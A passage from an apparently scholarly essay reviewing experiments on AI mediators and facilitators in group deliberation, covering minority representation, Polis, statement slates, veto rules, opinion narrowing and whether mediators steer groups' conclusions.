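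Training is another possible explanation, because DeepMind had fine-tuned the Habermas Machine for its task and the 18 models were general-purpose. Greater general ability doesn't seem to close the gap, which ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models of very different sizes. Specialised training might do better, depending on what it rewards. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* trains a consensus writer with a prompt that tells it to label each opinion as for, against or unclear, count the labels and write a statement that takes the majority's position. The writer must still include substantive arguments from all sides. Under this rule, a 49% minority can get its arguments into the statement but can't influence the conclusion.

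The most likely explanation is group size, or more exactly the rarity of a view. In a group of five, one dissenter is a fifth of the group. The Habermas Machine's statements average 126 words, which leaves room for about 25 words per member. A 600-word summary of 300 opinions has room for two words each, so the model has to leave most of them out, and points that only a few people made are the easiest to omit. The DeliberationBank researchers also attribute the wider gap on tariffs to the scarcity of minority responses. They found that the average score rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off. So more input doesn't make summaries worse in general, but an average over everyone is a poor measure of how well the summaries represent the few people with unusual views.

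No experiment has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by running the test of blandness in groups of different sizes, with and without a critique round, and asking the people in the minority to rate the results.

The number of people who hold a view may also be the wrong basis for deciding whether a text should keep it. When United States agencies propose a regulation, they have to invite public comments and answer the significant ones, and a single comment can matter because its writer knows something that nobody else does. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments written by language models with comments submitted by people. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the people's, while claims from experience fell to 0.8% of the models' claims. The models were writing comments, not summarising them, so this is only indirect evidence about mediators, but it suggests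 that personal experience is at particular risk of being left out. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which uses 1,260 comments on a food-assistance rule, argues that the usual accuracy scores can't show whether a model's reading of public comments is faithful.

### Polis: mapping opinions instead of merging them

One response is to stop asking for a single statement. Suppose a council consults 100 residents about the voting age. Sixty want it lowered to 16 for all elections, 15 want it lowered only for local elections, and 25 want to keep it at 18.

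Polis, which began in 2012 and became famous through its use in Taiwan, is the best-known system for showing such divisions. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The organiser supplies some short statements, and participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. They can also submit their own, of up to 140 characters. The software groups people who vote alike into clusters and reports where the clusters agree and differ. People write the statements, so a language model cannot blur them.

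Polis also identifies statements with what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose the software puts the 75 residents who favour some change in one cluster and the other 25 in a second. One statement gets approval from 72 people in the large cluster and 5 in the small one, or 77% of all residents. Another gets approval from 54 and 18, or 72% of each cluster. Group-informed consensus ranks the second statement higher, even though fewer residents approve it overall.

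In this example, the larger cluster hides the 15 people who want a change for local elections only. Polis can report only two to five clusters, so it may merge a small group with its neighbours. Gelauff also shows that nobody can recreate the exported clusters from the votes alone, because each update of the clustering starts from the previous one. Yet official reports and newspapers tend to present the number of clusters as a fact about the public. A minority view can also be lost earlier, because the organiser decides which participants' statements to accept. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse the data after voting closes.

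The drawback of Polis is that it doesn't produce a proposal. A statement of 140 characters has little room for conditions or trade-offs, and a long list of popular short statements may not add up to a workable policy. Someone has to turn the results into a text, which may again leave out some participants' views.

### A slate of statements with guaranteed places

A slate of a few statements, as in *Generative Social Choice*, is a shorter alternative. Gelauff mentions a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary chosen with a social-choice method than by Polis's own summary. That trial used a different algorithm, but it supports the general idea of choosing statements for how well they represent people.

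With 100 people and five statements, the procedure assigns 20 people to each statement. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, applies to any group of 20 or more. If everyone in the group would rate some statement at or above a certain level, whether or not it is one of the five, then at least one of them must rate their assigned statement at or above that level too. For example, if 20 people would each give "keep the voting age at 18" a 5 out of 6, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement 5 or higher.

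The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It searches for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the search with everyone else.

The proof that this works is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people all rate their assigned statements below 5 but would all rate some other statement 5 or higher. When the procedure assigned the first of them, all 20 were still available, so that other statement would have had at least 20 ratings of 5 or higher. The procedure picks the statement with the best twentieth-highest rating, so the statement it chose in that round must also have had at least 20 ratings of 5 or higher. The person it assigned in that round must therefore have rated the chosen statement 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

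The guarantee requires perfect predictions and a perfect search through all possible statements. The researchers used GPT-4o for both. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, so a real slate can only approximately meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also has a threshold. Of the 100 residents, the 60 who want votes at 16 can claim three statements and the 25 who want no change can claim one. The last statement has to serve the remaining 20, made up of 5 opponents of change and the 15 who want the local option. Those 15 are too few to claim a statement of their own, though they could on a longer slate of seven, where about 14 people are enough.

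Researchers tried this with real people in a pilot study on abortion. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, generated five statements and had a second sample of 100 people rate the statements. They then assigned 20 people from the second sample to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Three of the statements favoured legal abortion, one opposed it and one fell in between.

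For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements. That slate represented 78 people excellently or exceptionally, so most of the benefit comes from having several statements rather than from the algorithm. It also included a statement supporting a ban on abortion in all cases, a view that the algorithm's slate served less well. Five people would have given that statement the top rating but rated their assigned statement lower. The algorithm's guarantee didn't protect them because they were fewer than 20.

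*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Two statements of equal length would make a view held by nine people look as common as the opposite view held by one, so the larger group gets nine-tenths of the words. With a limit of 100 words, the three groups of residents would get 60, 25 and 15. The smallest group now has its own statement, but only enough words for something like "Let 16-year-olds vote in local elections only, where decisions affect their schools and buses."

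In tests on drug reviews and suggestions for improving an American city, this version scored better than simple prompting and better than a version with five statements of any length, which had matched some people very poorly. A language model supplied the ratings in these tests. The new version took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, compared with 7 to 12 for the five-statement version.

Slates answer Mouffe's objection that a consensus hides the people it excludes, at least for groups above the threshold. A council that receives three statements, one for lowering the voting age to 16, one against and one in between, knows more about its residents but still has to vote on the question.

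### One statement, with a veto for minorities

Chooi and colleagues keep the single statement and change the rule that selects it. They argue that the Schulze method, the Habermas Machine's voting rule, is a poor test of common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Their alternative, the proportional veto core, comes from the economist Hervé Moulin's work in the early 1980s. Under this rule, the larger a group is, the more easily it can block a statement. For example, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if there are other statements that every member prefers to it, and these make up more than 70% of all the alternatives.

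Applied to the Habermas Machine, with five members and sixteen drafts, this rule would let a single member block the three drafts they like least. Two members could block any draft if they both preferred the same ten others to it. The members can satisfy the rule by taking turns striking out the remaining draft they like least, until each has struck three and one draft is left.

Chooi and colleagues give an example in which the two rules give different results. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts, which the voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insulting draft best, the Schulze method elects it, because the method resists clones and so counts the 99 neutral drafts as no more than one. Under the veto rule, a minority of 40% can block the insulting draft, since they prefer the other 99% of the drafts.

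The researchers tested the idea on simulated people. For each of six political topics, they used GPT-5-mini to simulate 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements to pick a winner. The researchers then checked whether any group among the full 100 could block that winner. Their score, the critical epsilon, is 0 if no group can. Otherwise, it is the margin by which the most successful group exceeds the threshold for blocking.

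On abortion, the most demanding topic for most of the rules, the veto rule's winners averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method's averaged 0.0108, and a randomly chosen statement averaged 0.0609 (lower is better). The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule on all six topics, but the average gap on abortion was only about one percentage point. The test also favored the veto rule, because it measured exactly what that rule is designed to achieve. So the experiment gives little reason to think that the Schulze method usually overrides minorities, although the method doesn't guarantee that it won't.

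Letting a language model write the common-ground statement worked well for a mixed population but badly for one made up only of conservatives. These are the average scores on abortion, where lower is better:

| Source of the statement | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model shown 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
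| Model shown descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Even after reading 20 statements from this population, the model wrote one that the population's members could block more easily than a statement picked at random. Abortion was the extreme case. On most other topics, the model did much better once it had descriptions of the voters. Chooi and colleagues had predicted a decline because developers train these models to suit the general population. If the same happens with real people, groups whose views are common among their members but unusual elsewhere, such as a religious congregation, would be most at risk. A minority within a mixed group might fare better.

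The veto rule gives a group one text it can act on, but like the worst-off rule, it may favour a vague draft that nobody has a strong reason to veto. It lets the minority keep out what it likes least, but doesn't put the minority's view into the statement.

How much protection the minority gets also depends on which drafts the model happens to write. Return to the 100 residents, and suppose that the 60 and the 25 both have the local option as their second choice, while the 15 prefer votes at 16 for all elections to no change. Treat drafts for the same policy as interchangeable. The residents' views stay the same in each row of this table, and only the mix of drafts changes:

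| Drafts for 16 in all elections | Drafts for 16 in local elections | Drafts for 18 | Policies that no group can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 25% | 16 in all elections |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 16 in all elections, or in local ones only |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 16 in local elections only |

When the drafts mirror the population, the 60 residents who favour votes at 16 for all elections get their first choice, and the veto doesn't help the other 40. When four-fifths of the drafts are for something else, the 25 can block votes at 16 for all elections, leaving only the policy that 15 people wanted most. The Schulze method would choose votes at 16 for all elections in every row, because 60 of the 100 residents prefer it to each alternative.

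Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, generating each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter. In this example, that would produce the first row. An organiser who wanted the veto to protect the 25 would need a different mix and have to explain to the 60 why their policy appeared in so few of the drafts.

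## Whether opinions narrow more than in ordinary group discussion

Group members' opinions can become more alike even if the group's statement is specific and fair to the minority. In the Habermas Machine experiments, group agreement rose by about eight points, but it didn't rise among people who only read one another's opinions. Supporters count that rise as a success, while critics suspect flattening. To settle this, researchers need to know why members changed their opinions, and how much they would have changed them if they had talked to each other without the AI.

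### Three explanations for the same result

Suppose three people in a group of five support lowering the voting age to 16, two oppose it, and one of the opponents ends the session in favour. This person may have read a better argument. They may have deferred to the majority, either to fit in or because they thought three people were more likely to be right than two. Or they may still be opposed and have reported agreement out of politeness. Group agreement rises from 20 to 60 in each case, but further research would find different results depending on which explanation is correct.

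| Explanation | Private opinion | A month later | Arguments the person can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasons | Changes | Mostly lasts | More than before, for both sides |
| Deference to the majority | May change | Tends to fade once the group has gone | Few new ones |
| Politeness | Stays the same | Same as before the session | Same as before |

These predictions have exceptions. People also forget good reasons, so a change that fades isn't necessarily conformity, and someone who treats a majority as evidence may keep the new view for years. The last column is probably the most useful. Someone persuaded by an argument should be able to say what it was and still make the case for their old view.

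Politeness towards other group members probably doesn't explain the Habermas Machine's results, because its users answer privately and never meet. They might still want to please the researchers.

### Fewer extreme opinions or fewer distinct ones

Opinions can become less extreme without becoming more alike, and the reverse. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and compare three ways their ratings might change:

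| | Ratings | Average distance from the midpoint | Gap between the furthest two | Different positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 2.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Everyone moderates | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Two camps form | 1, 1, 1, 7, 7 | 3.0 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyone agrees | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who measured only extremity would report a large effect when all five people moderate their views, even though they still disagree. The same researcher would report no effect when all five come to agree, because the average opinion is exactly as extreme as before.

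### How much people narrow one another's opinions

When people who already lean the same way talk to each other, they often end up further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* gives the example of jurors whose median choice of punitive award before they meet is $1 million. If the group polarises, it will award more than that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) quotes a description of how this distorts discussion, with members becoming reluctant to mention anything that contradicts the emerging consensus.

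*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard explanations for why people's views change in group discussion. According to social comparison theory, people adjust their views towards what seems to be the group's norm. According to persuasive arguments theory, people respond to the arguments they hear, and a group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side. If the second theory is right, a change based on reasons is not always a good sign, because people can be persuaded by real arguments after hearing a lopsided selection of them.

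Organised deliberation has a better record. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analysed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave them 2,601 cases. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three kinds of distortion:

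| Distortion | What it means | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' opinions move closer together | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | The average moves towards the view of the men, the better educated or the better off | 45% to 48% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Homogenisation was the only one of the three that happened more often than its opposite, and the effect was tiny. The 0.013 is a fall in the standard deviation, a measure of spread that can't exceed 0.5 on this scale. Luskin and colleagues illustrate the size with a group of twenty whose spread starts at 0.245. If one person at each end moves a tenth of the scale towards the middle and nobody else moves, the spread falls by 0.015. Participants changed their minds by about a fifth of the scale on average, but they moved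 in different directions.

James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, co-wrote the study, so it isn't a neutral assessment. The polls are also designed to prevent conformity. Organisers mix people at random, discourage shows of hands, and don't ask groups to agree on anything. Luskin and colleagues expect more homogenisation where a group has to reach consensus, because the task demands it. Groups using an AI mediator have roughly that task, so a deliberative poll is a demanding standard to compare them with.

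Discussion may not have caused even the small narrowing in the polls. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberations about technology policy, each with a control group that answered both surveys without deliberating in between. The variance of the control group's opinions (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 6.8% per question in the first event and 5.8% in the second. Among people who deliberated, it fell by 4.0% and 9.3%, slightly less than in the control group in the first event and slightly more in the second. If opinions in the polls' groups had started with a standard deviation of 0.245, as in the example, the narrowing seen in the control groups would have reduced it by 0.007 or 0.008, over half of the 0.013 that Luskin and colleagues found.

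The medians don't show that discussion pushed opinions apart on some questions and together on others. In the first event, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the control group. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers, in which deliberation increased polarisation in about half and reduced it in the rest. Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups discuss how to divide money in a laboratory game, and found that discussion moderated people's preferences instead of polarising them.

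### Can statistics separate persuasion from conformity?

Goyal and colleagues propose a measure they call opinion mixing, based on the order of participants from most opposed to most in favour. This order stays the same if everyone moves towards the average by the same proportion, but changes if some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics. To measure the change, Goyal and colleagues calculate a rank correlation between the orders before and after, which is 1 when nobody has changed places. The correlation was lower for people who deliberated than for the control group on 69 of 71 questions in the first event and 41 of 44 in the second, which they interpret as a sign that people reconsidered their views.

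However, they calculated it across all participants rather than within each discussion group, so conformity could produce the same pattern. Suppose three people in one room start at 2, 3 and 8 out of 10 and all settle on 3, while three in another room start at 2, 8 and 9 and all settle on 8. The person who started at 8 in the first room now ranks below the person who started at 2 in the second, even though everyone followed the majority in their own room.

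A third event, held with American colleges, provides better evidence of persuasion. Opinions in a room moved towards the side that its speakers had supported, and they moved further when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes. People who only followed the majority would have no reason to respond to how well a point was supported. This is a correlation, though. People who had changed their minds after reading the briefing materials might have both spoken more persuasively and reported different opinions afterwards.

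Researchers could apply the rank measure to the Habermas Machine's public data, preferably within groups. The people who read each other's opinions without a mediator would be the control.

### One AI that seeks agreement and one that brings in missing views

Xia and colleagues compared two ways of using AI in a live discussion. Their "supportive" AI summarised what people had said, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. Their "deliberative" AI compared the conversation with profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 people in the Netherlands, chose a point of view that nobody had expressed, and raised objections from that perspective, with evidence. For example, if everyone in the group supported wind farms, it could introduce an opponent's concerns.

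Sixteen master's students took part, in four groups of four. Each group discussed compulsory home energy improvements with one AI and offshore wind power with the other. Five times, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, then the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message.

With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate, and fewer individuals moved towards their group's original lean. Many participants kept their original position, so hearing the missing viewpoint may have done more to stop people from drifting than to change their minds. Participants rated the deliberative AI higher than the supportive AI for balancing the arguments (5.17 against 3.98)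 and, by a smaller margin, for reducing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86).

Four groups are far too few to establish any of this, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Each group also discussed a different policy with each AI, so the policy may explain part of the difference. No group worked without AI, so the supportive AI may have caused the shift towards the extremes, or the students might have shifted anyway. The study also measured movement towards a group's original lean, not whether its members ended up closer to one another. It supports a warning about what an AI that looks for agreement might do in a like-minded group, but not the claim that such an AI makes opinions more uniform.

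### ArgumentBot: a wider range of arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a similar idea on a much larger scale and with a control group. They asked 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and turned the answers into a list of arguments. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, ArgumentBot randomly picked an argument from the list that nobody had raised and asked, "Have you considered...?"

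The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and counted the distinct arguments that people in each group mentioned, excluding the bot's messages.

| Role shown to participants | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

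In the second experiment, only the two moderator versions had a statistically significant effect on the number of arguments each person mentioned. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. A moderator that people know is an AI can therefore broaden a discussion, which counts against the idea that AI always narrows what people talk about.

The bot supplied three arguments in each discussion, and any that a participant repeated added to the group's count. The whole increase of between one and two arguments could therefore have come from people repeating the bot's suggestions. Those suggestions are still useful to someone who hadn't thought of them. But if thousands of groups used the same list, their discussions might become more alike, even if each one covered more arguments.

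People didn't feel better represented either, and in the second experiment they rated the discussion as less representative under three of the bot's four labels. Vuk and colleagues suggest that a list of expert and mainstream arguments may leave people with fringe views feeling less represented. The range of arguments widened in the experiments, but Vuk and colleagues didn't report whether participants' opinions on AI in healthcare moved closer together.

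### Talking to an AI instead of a group

The largest AI experiments on extreme opinions involve one person at a time. *Beyond argumentation* describes two preregistered experiments, with 5,000 participants, in which a chatbot used Socratic dialogue, asking people to spell out the arguments behind their views on disputed issues in the United States.

The first experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that only corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions on whether to restrict gun ownership on mental health grounds became significantly more moderate after the dialogue. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also gave more money across party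 lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

The donations make politeness a less likely explanation, since people rarely spend money just to seem agreeable. An analysis of the conversations also suggests that people considered other perspectives more, although their arguments didn't get better. But the effects were concentrated among people who initially had little confidence in their views and were easily swayed by cues from political elites. These people may have had the most to learn, or been the most ready to defer to a chatbot. Only some of the effects lasted a month, which doesn't settle which explanation is right.

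None of these results shows that people's opinions became less distinct. A person who moves from 7 to 6 on abortion still disagrees with one who moves from 1 to 2, and each may now have more to say. No comparison group discussed the issue with other people, so the experiments can't show whether the chatbot moderates opinion more than an ordinary conversation would.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* comes closer, because everyone went on to talk in a group. The researchers first had people spend seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about a policy, writing down their own reflections or watching an unrelated video. The 391 groups of three then discussed the policy, with no AI in the chat. They rated it on a seven-point scale before and after the discussion, and the gap between each group's two most extreme members shrank in all three conditions:

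| Preparation | Groups | Average reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 131 | 0.37 |
| Written reflection | 132 | 0.45 |
| Questions from an AI | 128 | 0.56 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that AI might add to the narrowing caused by human discussion, but the extra narrowing is only about a fifth of a point, and the paper reports no test of whether the three reductions differ. The measurement also started after the preparation, so it leaves out any effect the chatbot had on the gap before the discussion. Over the whole session, individuals moved by almost the same amount in every condition (0.73 points with the chatbot and 0.79 with the video).

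The groups that had prepared with the chatbot also did better on a standard index of discussion quality, which gives higher scores for justification and respect. This makes it more plausible that they converged by exchanging reasons. The researchers used the same language model to ask the questions and score the discussions, but they checked its scores against a second model and a sample of human ratings.

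### Facilitators and decisions with a right answer

Psychologists often study premature agreement by giving a group a decision with one best answer and dividing the relevant facts among its members. Each member's share is misleading, so the group can find the best answer only by pooling their facts. Because researchers know the best answer, they can tell useful agreement from a shared mistake.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran such a task with 281 groups of five, who had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, some had an untrained human facilitator, and the rest had either a written reminder to share information or no help. Groups with the AI mentioned about 2.5 more of the 30 facts than groups with a human facilitator and 2.9 more than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in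 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 47% of the groups with a human facilitator.

The additional facts didn't lead to better decisions. Groups with the AI chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for groups without help, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Across all conditions, every member named the same city as the group's decision in 254 of the 281 groups, although only about a quarter of groups had chosen the best one. Groups evidently can agree on a wrong answer without an AI too. But members were reporting the group's decision, so some may have privately disagreed.

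*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a similar experiment with a hiring decision. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Groups of three that had its help sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice and were more likely to vote unanimously. They unanimously chose the best candidate in 56.5% of cases, compared with 32.6% without AI. When the AI addressed the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, instead of 1.7.

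More agreement was a good sign here because it came with more shared information and better choices. But the members had a common goal, since they would all receive a bonus if they unanimously picked the best candidate. A dispute about the voting age has no correct answer to check the agreement against, and the members may want different things even after sharing everything they know.

The charity experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* involved a choice of this kind. Its AI facilitators didn't significantly raise agreement, but there was little room for it to rise, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100. The researchers had also promised that groups with higher agreement would get a greater say in where the money went, so people had a reason to converge with or without an AI.

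### The comparison nobody has run

These experiments don't show that AI narrows opinion more than human discussion does. The charity experiment found no significant difference, and the reflection experiment found a small one that its researchers didn't test for significance. Both used AI facilitators or chatbots rather than a mediator that drafts a group statement. Repeated questioning can't explain the Habermas Machine's advantage over silent reading, since the readers also gave their opinions twice. But no published experiment appears to have compared the machine with a group of people talking among themselves.

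A fair test would randomly assign people to an AI mediator, a human mediator, an unassisted discussion, or two surveys with no discussion in between. All discussion groups would need the same instructions about whether to seek agreement. Otherwise the mediated groups might converge more only because someone had asked them to produce a common text. Researchers would then measure how extreme each group's opinions were and how much its members disagreed, and ask everyone privately for the best arguments on both sides. They would repeat these questions a month later, when participants no longer had a group or mediator to please.

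An AI mediator would probably narrow opinion more than a deliberative poll, where participants don't have to agree. It is much less clear that it would narrow opinion more than a committee that has to approve a single text by the end of the evening.

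## Whether the mediator pulls groups toward its own leanings

If an AI mediator brings opinions closer together, it may also influence where they meet. Steering can happen in at least three ways. For a group discussing votes at 16, they might look like this:

| Route | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts what fits its own leanings | Most of the drafts propose votes at 16 in local elections, which nobody suggested | All the drafts, including the rejected ones |
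| The model mispredicts what some members want | It counts a reluctant opponent as a supporter, so a draft in favour wins the simulated election 3–2 | Predicted rankings beside the members' real ones |
| The model gives weight to some contributions by repeating them | A summary returns to one person's argument three times and mentions another's once | Transcripts, and the decisions of groups without an AI |

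Only the first route requires the model to have leanings. A perfectly centrist model can still steer a group by misreading one member's opinion or repeating another's. In the Habermas Machine, the same reward model predicts the votes in all four elections that decide which statements members see, so a mistake about one person can affect every one of those statements.

### The slant test in the virtual assembly

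Tessler and colleagues looked for slant in their virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, which met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether groups that never met moved in the same direction. On five questions they did:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
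| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

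The groups may have moved in the same direction because the better arguments on these questions favour the same side and each group found them. Opinion might also have moved without any AI, as it sometimes does between two surveys. Another possibility is that the groups moved together because they all used the same model. A simple left-wing slant in the model doesn't explain the shifts well, since support for national pride rose and support for free childcare didn't. But all five shifts were towards agreeing with the position in the survey, as one would expect if the model tended to write affirmative statements.

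The researchers tested for this with the line they had drawn from "disagree" to "agree" for each question. For each group, they calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a higher share had more members who moved towards agreeing. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, P = 0.152). If slant and movement were unrelated, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 15% of the time.

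### What the null result can exclude

This slope isn't statistically significant, but the effect may not be zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.26. The description suggests that the slope relates the share of statements leaning towards "agree" to the share of members who move towards agreeing. If so, and if 90% of the statements on some question leaned towards "agree" instead of 50%, the best estimate is that an extra 4% of members would move that way (0.4 × 0.11). At the top of the interval it would be 10%. A very powerful slant is therefore unlikely, but a slant could still explain a good part of a rise of 12 or 15 points.

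A slant common to all groups is harder to detect. Suppose that in every group, on every question, 80% of the statements lean towards "agree" and support rises by ten points. The slope compares groups with more slanted statements to groups with less slanted ones, but here every group has the same slant. The average share of statements leaning towards "agree" would reveal the problem, since it would be 80% rather than 50%, but the researchers' argument relies on the slope.

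The measure is also crude. It records which side of the median a statement falls on but not how far, and the scores behind it only roughly match people's own ratings. Random error of this kind tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. A scale from "disagree" to "agree" also can't capture a new proposal that changes the subject, such as the idea of non-coercive ways to raise turnout that the machine introduced in the session on compulsory voting.

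The article's main text is right to say that the result "argues against" the claim that bias in the model drove the shifts, but its one-page summary says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which the test can't establish. A stronger test would be to give the same opinions to two mediators that researchers had tuned in opposite directions, then check whether the groups reached different positions.

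### Dividing real money with an AI in the chat

The charity experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* included groups without an AI, although it tested facilitators, not mediators. In November 2025, its groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately proposed a split among three of the charities, chatted for five minutes and then proposed a second split.

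The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all using the same short prompt. The second, with 675 people, compared two versions of the Gemini facilitator with no facilitator. One version summarised the discussion, and the other intervened when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement or a silent member. Both prompts told the model to be neutral and not to introduce ideas.

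| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus (0–100 scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages per chat from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

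The differences in consensus were not significant, but groups with either facilitator donated less to the Global Fund for Women, a shift that measuring consensus alone would have missed. An even split gives each charity 33%, so a shift of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of that share.

The researchers describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators make eighteen comparisons, and on average about one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had P-values below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for eighteen tests. However, the test assumes that observations are independent. If the researchers counted each person separately, the test overstated the certainty, because members of a group usually ended up with nearly the same split.

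They suggest the third route as the mechanism. When a facilitator recaps the discussion, it often restates the splits that members have proposed, and everyone else can then adjust to an unusual one. In one chat with Gemini about two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans, one member proposed 40/40/20 and another proposed 50/50/0 but said they could change. Gemini mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five consecutive messages, and the group adopted it. But Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, and all three members had favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result alone.

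The researchers inferred this mechanism from reading transcripts and did not test it. They point out that the shifts were larger for charities on which people's proposals varied more, but those charities would also show larger differences by chance. The direction of the main shift counts against the first route, since a left-leaning model would be unlikely to take money away from a women's rights charity.

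Other transcripts show the first two routes more clearly. GPT-5 mini opened one chat by offering three splits of its own between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid to Sudan, and one member picked one of them. Later, another member asked for 40-40-20, with 20 for the rainforest. The facilitator recorded 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan, then averaged everyone's numbers and proposed 45% for Sudan. With the correct figures, Sudan's share would have been 52%. The chat ended seconds later, so the mistake had no effect, but a busy group could easily have accepted it.

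Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many of those who did said it made the discussion more inclusive, and people who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer going without one. Yet members didn't participate more equally, nor did they rate themselves as feeling more heard. A facilitator can evidently make a discussion feel more inclusive by acknowledging everyone, without making participation more equal. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, although its survey had no question about trust. In the first study, people preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per chat while the three group members together wrote about 100.

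The models tested were small, fast ones from 2025, now several generations old. Newer models may misread people less often, but there is less reason to expect them to stop repeating people's proposals, since a summary has to repeat them. The experiment also had no human facilitators, who might steer a group the same way when they recap.

### How current models lean

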